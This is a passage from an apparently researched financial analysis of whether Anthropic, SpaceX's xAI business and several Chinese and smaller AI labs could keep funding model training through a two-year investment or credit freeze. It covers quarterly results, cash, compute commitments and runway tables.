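On the other hand, the $9.7 billion may overstate research compute. Kahn describes it as the cost of developing future models, separate from the $2.4 billion for serving customers. Anthropic's compute bill for the second quarter was $5.6 billion. If that bill included serving customers, the two half-year figures, which total $12.1 billion, would leave $6.5 billion for the first quarter. That is more than all of Anthropic's costs in those three months, including salaries. The $9.7 billion therefore probably includes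 some of the cost of serving customers. If it includes the full $2.4 billion, research compute was $7.3 billion and cover was 1.5.

### The third quarter

An amendment of 2 November added results for July to September. Revenue rose to $17.0 billion, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. The company gave two main reasons, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). It had rented $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and it had recorded $2.0 billion of charges for matching its employees' donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

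Anthropic still had to pay cash for the computing it rented. Its spending on compute and infrastructure rose 77% in three months, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47%. Compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents. The adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). If all compute counts as research, cover on the adjusted basis fell from 1.4 in the second quarter to 1.3 in the third.

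About half of the quarter's compute bill came from these short-term deals, which makes the bill easier to cut than OpenAI's. Anthropic plans to replace them with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open. That will improve the margin, but Anthropic will no longer be able to drop this cost within months.

The slowdown in revenue growth matters more. Sales grew 144% in the second quarter, adding $6.8 billion, but rose by only $5.4 billion in the third. Without price cuts and discounts, the growth in usage would have brought in about $600 million more. Mowshowitz blames a run of unpopular models, a strong rival in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and customers' objections to how Anthropic stores data from its Fable model, and expected growth to recover. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) raises a more worrying possibility, that demand for Anthropic's products,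 including its programming tool Claude Code, is close to its limit. One quarter of results isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### How much cash Anthropic has

Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June, shortly after it raised $65 billion from private investors. By 30 September it had $131.9 billion, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Reports from before the listing give one total or the other, depending on which date they use. Some reports give about $146.6 billion because they include an unused $14.8 billion credit line.

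Reports also differ on the size of the November share sale. The widely quoted $81 billion covers only the basic offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, and seven suppliers bought shares privately at the same price. The final amounts come from Anthropic's closing announcement (2026).

| | Shares, millions | Billions of dollars |
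|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public by Anthropic, including the banks' option | 1,103.4 | 91.6 |
| Sold to the public by existing shareholders | 23.6 | 2.0 |
| Sold privately by Anthropic to suppliers | 313.3 | 26.0 |
| Total | 1,440.3 | 119.5 |
| Received by Anthropic, before fees | 1,416.6 | 117.6 |

Existing shareholders took less than 2% of the money. Adding Anthropic's $117.6 billion to its September balance gives $249.5 billion, before fees and whatever it earned or spent after September. The calculations below use $250 billion and ignore the credit line.

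Investors wanted more shares than Anthropic had planned to sell. The company was still offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 on 17 November, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A day later it sold 19% more shares than that, at a price above the range.

### What the contracts add up to

Press reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $900.9 billion. They differ mainly because they count different contracts.

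| Billions of dollars | What the figure covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | Computing bought from cloud companies, at minimum | Kahn |
| 630 | Seven large service contracts and equipment leases, 70% of them non-cancellable | Tully |
| up to 750 | Cloud purchases and leases of chips | Kahn |
| about 800 | Commitments described in the October prospectus | Mowshowitz |
| 895.4 | All purchase commitments and leases, including those signed since September | Rijo |
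| 900.9 | The same, as updated on 10 November | EconoTimes |

Readers calculated the first four figures from the October prospectus, which left the overall total blank. The November amendments gave the total as $900.9 billion, which replaces the earlier estimates. Tully's 70% is still useful because it puts the non-cancellable part of those seven contracts at $441 billion.

Anthropic's cloud contracts require it to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110.0 billion with Amazon by April 2036, on top of the $44.9 billion it has promised Microsoft. If it spends less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference. It can end the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches the terms and doesn't fix the breach. The Microsoft contract also lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Spread evenly, the three minimums come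 to about $34 billion a year.

Anthropic is less firmly committed to the $213.8 billion of contracts that are conditional or can end early. For example, a $34.9 billion part of its deal with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, lapses if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on its building. Almost none of the $213.8 billion is due before October 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so getting out of these contracts would save Anthropic little in the first year of a drought and more in the second.

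Anthropic also has some flexibility at the sites it is equipping for itself, because it reserves buildings and power early and orders the chips later, when it has a better idea of what it needs. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so it can put off most of the spending on a site after reserving it.

### Payments due each year

Anthropic expects to pay $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, EconoTimes reports. The remaining $449 billion is due from 2031 to 2045, an average of about $30 billion a year.

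A table in the prospectus gives much smaller sums for single years: $5.2 billion for the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. It leaves out leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September, so it badly understates Anthropic's computing commitments.

A better estimate assumes that compute spending grows at a steady rate. Starting from $70.7 billion in the first year, it would have to grow about 26% a year to total $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The table below uses that rate and adds $18 billion a year for staff and everything else, which is four times Anthropic's third-quarter costs excluding compute and non-cash items. The last column compares the total with revenue at the third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year.

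| Twelve months to September | Contract payments, billions of dollars | With other costs | Revenue needed, as a multiple of the third-quarter pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 71 | 89 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 89 | 107 | 1.6 |
| 2029 | 112 | 130 | 1.9 |
| 2030 | 140 | 158 | 2.3 |

Only the first payment figure comes from Anthropic. The actual payments could rise faster or slower, but those between October 2027 and December 2030 must average about $117 billion a year to reach the published total.

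Anthropic could easily meet the last column if its recent growth continued. Its revenue was twelve times higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Two more quarters of 47% growth would bring it to $146 billion a year, enough to cover every payment until autumn 2029. But if revenue stayed at the third-quarter level, Anthropic would fall short in every year of the table, by a total of $213 billion. Covering that shortfall would use up most of its $250 billion in cash, which is therefore better understood as a reserve against slow growth than as spare money.

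Cape Fear Advisors projected Anthropic's revenue for the four quarters after September under two scenarios. If growth continues at the third quarter's rate, Anthropic will take in $193.6 billion. If growth keeps slowing as it did between the second and third quarters, Anthropic will take in $81.7 billion, about $7 billion less than it needs.

### Customers who can leave

Around 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or $13.1 billion, came from businesses that pay according to how much they use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or stop with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to only $10.8 billion of future revenue. That is about two months of sales at the third-quarter pace, and 15% of what Anthropic must pay its suppliers over the following year.

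Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Few companies plan for a new expense to grow ninefold, and a finance department looking for savings in a recession would soon notice it. More than 11,900 customers now spend at least $100,000 a year and about 250 spend over $10 million, so Anthropic doesn't depend on a handful of buyers, but a downturn could still make thousands of customers cut spending at once.

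Anthropic may also choose to give up some revenue. It estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, roughly $2 billion, came from customers who broke its usage rules.

Anthropic has been offering large customers lower prices if they sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. This is the most direct remedy for the mismatch, though it gives up some revenue now to make later revenue safer. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company bases its computing commitments on a pessimistic forecast, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. He said this before Anthropic signed its big contracts with Google and Amazon in spring 2026, and nobody outside the company knows the current forecast. To cover the payments in the table above, even a pessimistic forecast would have to show revenue rising by almost 60% within two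 years.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic abruptly disabled its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after an export-control order from the US government on 12 June, according to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began returning on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

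The interruption lasted 19 days, all in the second quarter. At that quarter's average of $127 million a day, Anthropic's entire revenue over those days would have been $2.4 billion. It lost only part of that because it kept selling its other models, and revenue for the quarter still more than doubled. The damage was therefore small, but the order was short and came when demand was growing extremely fast.

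A longer ban would be more serious, though not immediately. If Anthropic lost half its revenue for six months at the third-quarter pace, it would be $17 billion worse off, about 7% of its cash. The greater risk is that customers would switch to another developer's model during those months and stay there. Anthropic would also still owe its suppliers for the machines it leases to run the banned model.

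### Whether lenders would keep building

Anthropic's future computing also depends on other companies' ability to borrow. Besides the loans for Google chips, the nearly $50 billion of debt in Epoch AI's August 2026 study includes $15.2 billion for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Their developers borrowed the money to build them, the company Fluidstack leases the sites from them, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. Google has agreed to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying.

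The study's optimism about financing depends on stronger companies sharing the risk. Of the nearly $50 billion, lenders provided only $4.5 billion, or 9%, without support from Google or Broadcom. Even with Google's support, the loans for the Lake Mariner site in New York State carry 7.75% interest. Lenders were mostly trusting Google and Broadcom, so the same method would work in an equity freeze only if those two companies kept offering guarantees.

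Money that lenders have already committed should keep arriving. The chip lenders agreed to release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment is delivered, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. A full lending freeze would therefore stop later deals rather than this one. Anthropic's November amendment added a warning that suppliers who lose their financing may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. On 25 October Elon Musk wrote that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies that depend on AI data centres for their revenue. His claim is weak evidence because his company SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and would gain if competing suppliers couldn't borrow. However, the high interest rates suggest that lenders were at least becoming more careful.

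### The three freezes

The next table starts with $250 billion and assumes that Anthropic pays every contract in full, keeps its other costs at $18 billion a year and buys no additional computing. Anthropic's costs don't fall with revenue, because it must pay for the machines either way. The last two rows go beyond the three freezes to show how much the company could withstand.

| | Revenue a year, billions of dollars | Shortfall, first year | Shortfall, second year | Cash left after 24 months | Runway in months |
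|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity freeze or full freeze, revenue level | 68 | 21 | 39 | 190 | over 48 |
| Full freeze with falling demand | 47 | 41 | 60 | 149 | 43 |
| Revenue falls by half | 34 | 55 | 73 | 122 | 38 |
| No revenue at all | 0 | 89 | 107 | 54 | 29 |

Anthropic could pay its contracts and its staff for two years with no customers. Even if second-year payments were $117 billion instead of the estimated $89 billion, it would have about $26 billion left.

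An equity freeze would change little for Anthropic, because it doesn't need to sell shares and its partners could keep borrowing to build for it. A long fall in its share price might force it to pay staff more in cash, but paying them in shares cost only about $1.1 billion in the third quarter. Shareholders would find it hard to make the company cut research to save money, because its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

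In a full freeze, Anthropic would have plenty of cash but less computing than it had planned. Its compute spending has been quadrupling each year, and at that pace it would reach about $100 billion in the first year and $400 billion in the second. Its contracts provide for $71 billion and $89 billion in those years, and some of the conditional capacity would never be built. Anthropic could buy more with its savings, but without lenders it would have to pay the full price of each machine upfront instead of renting it over five years, using cash it might need for the larger bills of 2029 and 2030. In the second year it would fall well behind its training roadmap, though it would still have more than twice the capacity it had in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI would be conserving cash.

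If demand also fell by 30%, Anthropic would lose $20 billion of revenue a year and save almost nothing. Training might not suffer at first, because researchers could use the machines that the company had paid for and customers no longer needed. Research compute could even grow. But after the 24 months Anthropic would have $149 billion left and face a shortfall of $82 billion in the following year. Its money would last about another year and a half, and it would be asking investors to return to a company whose sales were shrinking and whose contracts cost more every year.

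Anthropic would have to act long before then. It could let its short-term rentals lapse, starting with the SpaceX lease. It could also avoid ordering chips for the sites it has reserved and decline conditional capacity wherever its contracts allow. It would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments. Both are shareholders, which might make them more willing to accept slower payments, but in a slump they would have idle machines of their own and few other customers to replace Anthropic.

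## xAI: a model developer inside SpaceX

SpaceX's AI business, the former xAI, trains the Grok models, runs the social network X and rents out computing. About half its revenue comes from a lease that Anthropic can end at 90 days' notice. SpaceX has enough money to keep training Grok through a drought, but nowhere near enough to build the data centres it has told investors to expect in 2027. While chips are scarce, it has a strong reason to rent them to rivals instead of training on them.

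### From private rounds to a public listing

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and funded it by repeatedly raising money from private investors and lenders. In July 2025 it raised $5 billion in shares and $5 billion in debt. In January 2026 it raised another $20 billion, including $2 billion from Tesla, Musk's car company. It lost $6.4 billion in 2025, four times its 2024 loss, on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to daily.dev's *xAI burned $6.4B last year*. In the first quarter of 2026 the business spent $7.7 billion on equipment. At that pace, the January money would have lasted less than eight months.

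SpaceX announced on 2 February 2026 that it was buying xAI (PitchBook, *SpaceX Initiation Report*, 2026), and it paid in its own shares. The deal gave xAI a parent with a profitable business, the satellite internet service Starlink. But SpaceX's operations brought in only $6.8 billion of cash in 2025, less than the AI business spent on equipment in the first three months of 2026.

SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and told investors in August that the sale had raised $85.7 billion after costs (SpaceX, 2026). After the listing, it sold $25 billion of bonds at an average interest rate of 5.855% and used part of the money to repay a $20 billion short-term loan. It ended June with $100 billion in cash and securities.

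### The third-quarter accounts

SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company in the third quarter (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). The spending and cash figures come from SpaceX and from EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). The two operating cash flow figures are estimates.

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
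|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 7.8 | 14.58 |
| of which AI | 2.56 | 7.56 |
| of which Starlink and other connectivity | 4.3 | 5.25 |
| of which rockets | 0.96 | 1.77 |
| Operating income | −0.14 | 2.79 |
| Operating cash flow, estimated | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Capital expenditure | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| of which AI | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Cash and securities at the end of the quarter | 100 | 89.9 |

SpaceX burned $16 billion of cash in the second quarter, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. Its capital expenditure was $18.4 billion, which suggests that operations generated about $2.4 billion. In the third quarter, SpaceX spent $19.6 billion on equipment, while its reserves fell by about $10 billion and its debt hardly changed, so operations probably supplied most of the remaining roughly $10 billion.

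Starlink and the other connectivity services earned $2.37 billion of the $2.79 billion operating profit. That leaves about $0.4 billion for rockets and AI together, a large improvement on the second quarter, when AI alone lost $1.3 billion.

SpaceX owed $38.0 billion at the end of September, including the $25 billion of bonds. Nearly all the rest seems to come from deals linked to the investment firm Valor Equity Partners, in which SpaceX sold AI equipment and rented it back. Accounting rules treat those deals as loans, and SpaceX's accounts show $12.9 billion owed on them.

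### Who pays for the AI business

Advertising on X brought in $538 million of the AI revenue, and "solutions and infrastructure" brought in the other $7.02 billion (EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026)). Rent from Anthropic is the largest part of the $7.02 billion. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026, according to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026). At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 26% of SpaceX's total revenue.

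The remaining $3.3 billion came from other computing customers, Grok, subscriptions to X, and Grok Build, the coding tool called Cursor when SpaceX bought it. Grok's share was probably small. In the second quarter, before SpaceX owned Cursor, new computing contracts brought in $1.6 billion, and everything else in the AI business, including advertising, brought in about $1 billion. Unless Grok's sales grew several times over in three months, most of the growth since then must have come from renting out computing capacity and from Cursor.

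Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) values the Anthropic contract at nearly $45 billion if it runs to the end. But either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion, or 8% of the total. Google also rents computing from SpaceX, which in August expected payments from both companies to start rising late in the third quarter or in October. Both could eventually find cheaper computing elsewhere, because Anthropic is replacing short-term rentals with its own sites and Google makes its own chips.

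Demand for computing exceeds supply for now. In July SpaceX signed contracts worth $6.7 billion for six months of computing from October. It expected its annualised revenue to reach $100 billion in December, compared with an annualised $58 billion in the third quarter.

### Renting chips out or training Grok

Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and xAI moved its training to the newer Colossus 2, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus 2, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 in May. In the prospectus, SpaceX described the lease as a way to earn money from unused computing capacity.

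That may have been true at the time, but SpaceX has since planned for Grok to take a small share of its chips. An analyst asked in August how much of the 2027 capacity it would have to keep for training. Musk said that Grok's share would fall over time and guessed "maybe 10%". He expected SpaceX to have more than 2 gigawatts of AI computing by the end of 2026, measured by the electricity the machines draw. A tenth of that is 0.2 gigawatts. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and used about half of it for research. Grok would therefore be training on roughly a fifth of what OpenAI had used for research a year earlier. (Newer chips do more work per watt, and Grok's current share may be above 10%, so the real gap is probably smaller.)

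When SpaceX uses chips to train Grok, it gives up the rent they could have earned. Musk guessed that a watt of Nvidia's newest chips would bring in $30 to $50. If he meant revenue per year, 0.2 gigawatts would rent for $6 billion to $10 billion a year. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said new computing equipment was paying for itself in less than a year, which supports this guess. In the second quarter SpaceX added 0.4 gigawatts and spent $15.8 billion on AI equipment, or about $40 billion a gigawatt, so a one-year payback requires about $40 a watt. These prices reflect a shortage and would fall if customers wanted less computing.

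SpaceX can use the same 90-day clause to take back the chips it rents out, so it could greatly expand Grok's training within three months if Musk decided the next model was worth the lost rent. Microsoft and Amazon would find this harder because they sell much of their capacity under longer contracts.

Musk told investors in August that Grok 5 would be released before the end of 2026. He said its training would include all the data SpaceX had ever produced, which he thought would make it "by far the best engineer". The company also plans Grok models with several trillion parameters. SpaceX can easily afford a final training run for Grok 5, but experiments for Grok 5's successors would suffer more if renting kept crowding out research.

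### What the building plan would cost

Musk expects SpaceX's computing capacity at the end of 2027 to be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5, which means at least 7.5. To reach 7.5 gigawatts from 2, SpaceX would have to add 5.5. Epoch AI's figure for a typical site is $38 billion a gigawatt, so the expansion would cost about $209 billion, more than five times what SpaceX's operations generate in a year at the third-quarter pace.

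SpaceX's spending is already rising faster than it had forecast. In August, Johnsen expected capital expenditure in the next two quarters to be similar to the second quarter's $18.4 billion. By October, he expected $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter alone. Analysts cited by Gerut expected the company's spending to reach $197.4 billion in 2028 and its debt $350 billion in 2029.

SpaceX has therefore turned to lenders again. In October Goldman Sachs was arranging a separate company that would buy $40 billion of Nvidia chips for SpaceX to use, with money from investors led by Apollo Global Management. The debt would stay off SpaceX's accounts. Lenders were expecting about 7.75% on the debt secured by the chips and 8.3% on the riskiest portion, but talks on the price had reopened because the credit market was volatile. *SpaceX turns Nvidia GPUs into long-duration assets with US$40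 billion Apollo deal* (Yu, 2026) described the deal as part of a wider shift towards long-term financing of AI equipment.

If money ran short, SpaceX could slow down by leaving some sites without chips. It deliberately prepares more power and cooling than it needs, because these cost much less than chips, and aims to have 20 gigawatts of both by the end of 2027. It could also postpone its planned AI satellites, which Musk hopes to start launching in 2027. But it has decided to build only on Nvidia's chips and expects to receive a large share of Nvidia's output in 2027. Any firm orders for those chips would limit how quickly it could cut spending.

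### Musk's votes and Tesla's cash

Musk owns 39% of SpaceX's shares and controls 84% of the votes, according to a company profile on Google, so other shareholders can't force him to stop or continue training Grok. He also has more freedom than Zuckerberg to sell new shares, because he could sell many without losing his majority.

The price investors would pay is less certain. SpaceX sold its shares at $135 in June, and they were trading below that by August (Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026)). In October Musk promised a share to every American child. Gerut valued the gift at $10.5 billion for 72 million children, which implies a price of about $146 a share. At that price, the 13.6 billion shares listed in SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) were worth nearly $2 trillion. Selling new shares worth 2% of that total would have raised about $40 billion,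 as much as the Apollo deal.

Tesla is another possible source of money. Musk called a merger with SpaceX "a good idea" in October, when both companies had formed committees to consider one (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'*). *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) relays Wall Street Journal reporting that the companies could agree terms by the end of the year. They would pay in shares, so the merger would raise no new money, but it would put Tesla's cash and SpaceX's bills in one company.

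That could be valuable in a freeze, since two companies can exchange shares even when nobody will buy them for cash. But Tesla had only about $44 billion in cash and investments at the end of 2025, and it has its own factories and robots to pay for. Holders of half of all Tesla's shares would also have to approve, so not voting would count as opposing. Many shareholders might hesitate to rescue SpaceX's building plan during a slump.

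### The three freezes

SpaceX probably entered December with about $70 billion in cash, after two months of heavier spending. In the table, it keeps spending at the fourth-quarter rate of about $150 billion a year and receives no outside money. In the second row, SpaceX reaches its December revenue target and keeps 60 cents of each extra dollar as cash. In the last two rows, revenue falls from its third-quarter level but costs don't. The last column shows the yearly spending that would use up its cash in exactly 24 months.

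| Billions of dollars a year, except runway | Operating cash flow | Shortfall | Runway in months | Affordable spending for 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue at the third-quarter pace | 38 | 112 | 8 | 73 |
| Revenue reaches the December target | 63 | 87 | 10 | 98 |
| AI revenue falls by 30% | 29 | 121 | 7 | 64 |
| Anthropic leaves and nobody replaces it | 23 | 127 | 7 | 58 |

SpaceX couldn't sustain its fourth-quarter rate of spending for a full year in any row. But the $73 billion in the first row is close to its $78 billion pace in the third quarter, when it was already building quickly.

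Grok accounts for a small part of the spending. If it takes a tenth of AI capital expenditure at the third-quarter pace, that is $6.6 billion a year, and training cover is 5.8. If Grok took a quarter of the equipment and spending stayed at the fourth-quarter rate, cover would still be about 1.2. As with Alphabet, these ratios apply only if research gets the cash first.

In an equity freeze, SpaceX could still borrow, but probably not enough for its whole plan. With $150 billion of spending and revenue at its third-quarter level, it would need about $154 billion of loans over 24 months after using up its reserves. Its debt would reach about $190 billion, or 17 times its current annualised operating profit. That profit is growing fast, but Johnsen wants to keep an investment-grade rating. SpaceX would have to slow construction, and it would probably protect the capacity it rents out first,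 because tenants' rent can repay lenders, while Grok earns too little to support much debt.

A full freeze would make the choice between rent and training harder. Capital expenditure on rockets and satellites was only $3.1 billion in the third quarter, so SpaceX could protect it for about $13 billion a year. It would have good reason to, because Starlink needs rockets to launch the satellites that earn its profits. Of the $73 billion SpaceX could afford, about $60 billion would remain for AI, enough to add roughly 1.6 gigawatts a year. SpaceX would then have about 3.6 gigawatts at the end of 2027 instead of at least 7.5, and a tenth of that would give Grok 0.36 gigawatts instead of 0.75.

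Musk could make up the difference by raising Grok's share to 21%. At his guess of $30 to $50 a watt, SpaceX would give up $12 billion to $20 billion of rent a year, or a third to a half of its operating cash flow. Anthropic would have plenty of cash in this freeze but too few new data centres, so it would have good reason to keep its lease and might pay more for it. SpaceX would probably take the rent and let Grok fall behind its roadmap, unless Musk thought Grok was close to overtaking its rivals.

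If AI demand also fell, Anthropic could leave within three months and Google might cut back too. SpaceX would lose much of its income, but Colossus 1 and its more than 220,000 chips would be free for Grok. That would be a substantial gain, since xAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 615,000 H100 chips. SpaceX would have little reason to buy more equipment for tenants who had gone, and Starlink's operating profit of about $9.5 billion a year would help pay for electricity, staff and rockets. xAI could then train Grok on more chips than it does now, even as SpaceX abandoned most of its expansion.

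## Chinese developers and Western laboratories with little revenue

Seven Chinese companies and three Western laboratories also train large models, mostly on far smaller budgets than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Some of them could get through a two-year funding freeze on one large fundraising round, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have profits they could draw on. But all ten are behind the leaders, and their costs are low partly because they can learn from what the leaders have done. US export rules also limit which chips the Chinese firms can buy, so money can't fully solve their chip shortage.

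### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Alibaba's main business is online shopping, but it also runs a large cloud service and trains the Qwen models. Tencent, which trains the Hy models, earns most of its money from games, advertising and payments. The table applies the earlier calculation to the third quarter of 2026, in billions of dollars at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. Alibaba's spending figure is from 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026), and its operating cash flow is from 东方财富网. Tencent's figures are from 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026).

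| | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 2.3 | 7.5 | 69% |
| Tencent, as reported | 0.4 | 9.7 | 96% |
| Tencent, counting computing prepayments as capital expenditure | 13.2 | 22.6 | 41% |

Tencent's reported operating cash flow looks very weak because it includes about $12.8 billion in advance payments for computing. The last row is a fairer comparison with companies that buy their own chips. If the prepayments don't recur, Tencent can pay for its equipment from its operations. But the prepayments helped move Tencent from about $22 billion of net cash to $2 billion of net debt within six months, according to 虎嗅网.

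Tencent and Alibaba could keep their AI teams going on existing chips, and an investment freeze would mainly stop them from adding more. Tencent lost $2.3 billion on new AI products in the quarter, but the whole group made an operating profit of $8.8 billion, according to its results announcement. Alibaba's AI laboratory and apps lost $1.6 billion, while the group made an operating profit of $4.3 billion.

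A freeze that began in December 2026 would be especially badly timed for Alibaba, covering almost exactly the period when it most needs outside money. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028. In August, Alibaba sold HK$80 billion ($10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI, enough to cover its cash shortfall for only two quarters at the current rate. However, Wu also said changing rules on computing exports might lead the company to cut its long-term building plans anyway.

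ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is in a stronger position. It made about $20 billion of profit on $120 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and banks lent it about $30 billion, according to 董 in *字节跳动上半年营收直追Meta，但受AI投入拖累，利润降至200亿美元*. It raised its 2026 equipment budget of 160 billion yuan by at least 25%, Feng (2026) reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*. The new budget is at least $30 billion, less than the roughly $40 billion ByteDance would earn in a year at its first-half pace. ByteDance is private and publishes no cash-flow statement, so it is hard to tell how much of its profit arrives as cash.

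### DeepSeek's $23 billion

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and took no outside money for more than two years. Its first outside round closed in June 2026 at over $7 billion, and Liang invested enough to keep control (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In October it raised another 105.5 billion yuan, or $15.8 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* puts its value after that round at about $92 billion.

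DeepSeek's sales would pay for almost none of its computing. From January to July it took in 475 million yuan and spent about 11 billion on renting servers and buying chips, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Even if it had no other costs and used all that computing for research, its training cover would be 0.04. But DeepSeek has raised 155 billion yuan. If it has spent about 10 billion of that, the rest would last more than seven years at its January-to-July rate of spending, or 24 months if it almost quadrupled its spending to about $11 billion a year.

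DeepSeek would get less computing for $15.8 billion than an American developer would. 凤凰网 reported that the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from 15 million to 19 million yuan during the four months of the second round, more than five times the price in most countries. If DeepSeek spent all the money on such servers, it would get what about $3 billion buys elsewhere. It can avoid some of this extra cost by renting or by using Chinese chips.

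Investors would find it hard to make Liang spend less. He holds all the votes, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, and nearly all the first-round investors agreed to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek lists sooner. Politics may be a greater risk to DeepSeek's funding. In July the company paused its second round after posts spread online about remarks Liang allegedly made on China's reliance on Nvidia (*DeepSeek’s $71 Billion Boom Collides With an Awkward Nvidia Question* (2026)). The round resumed within weeks and ended at twice its original target.

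### Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai

The other Chinese specialists started 2026 with much less money. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the twelve months to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the twelve months to June 2025. But Epoch AI's cost breakdown gives almost the same sum for MiniMax over only nine months. One of the two periods is probably wrong, so MiniMax's annual rate could have been as high as $189 million. Z.ai's figures are consistent, but they leave out hardware that the company owns, and it spent $183 million of the $216 million in the last six months, an annual rate of $366 million.

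MiniMax and Z.ai each raised roughly $600 million when they listed. At their 2025 rates of loss, that would have lasted MiniMax about 21 months and Z.ai about a year. Their training cover was about −0.8 and −0.6 respectively, so they depended on investors as heavily as OpenAI does, but they needed hundreds of millions of dollars rather than tens of billions.

Their bills have probably grown a great deal since. DeepSeek's yearly spending on computing rose about sixteenfold between 2025 and the first seven months of 2026. If Z.ai's spending on research compute grew as fast from $216 million, it would now be about $3.4 billion a year. In September Z.ai began selling $5 billion of shares and convertible bonds, which would cover about 18 months of spending at that rate. MiniMax's annualised revenue had risen 500% by August (钛媒体's *烧钱与营收并进，DeepSeek被曝前七个月收入4.75亿元，Minimax连夜披露ARR暴涨500%*), but from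 a very small base.

Moonshot, which trains the Kimi models, is private. At the end of 2025 it raised $500 million, and its founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff that it held more than 10 billion yuan. That would cover about six months of DeepSeek's current spending on computing. Moonshot has since released larger models and has probably raised more money, so that figure is a poor guide to how long its cash would last now.

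### Following the leaders

Denain and Wu say a follower can save on experiments by reading published research, hearing rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, or learning that something is possible. It can also train on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not distil American models, even if that meant falling behind Chinese rivals for a while.

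The savings have kept followers close to the leading developers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026). The gap was slightly wider than in October 2025 and about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, but ByteDance keeps most of its models closed, so the measure doesn't cover every Chinese developer.

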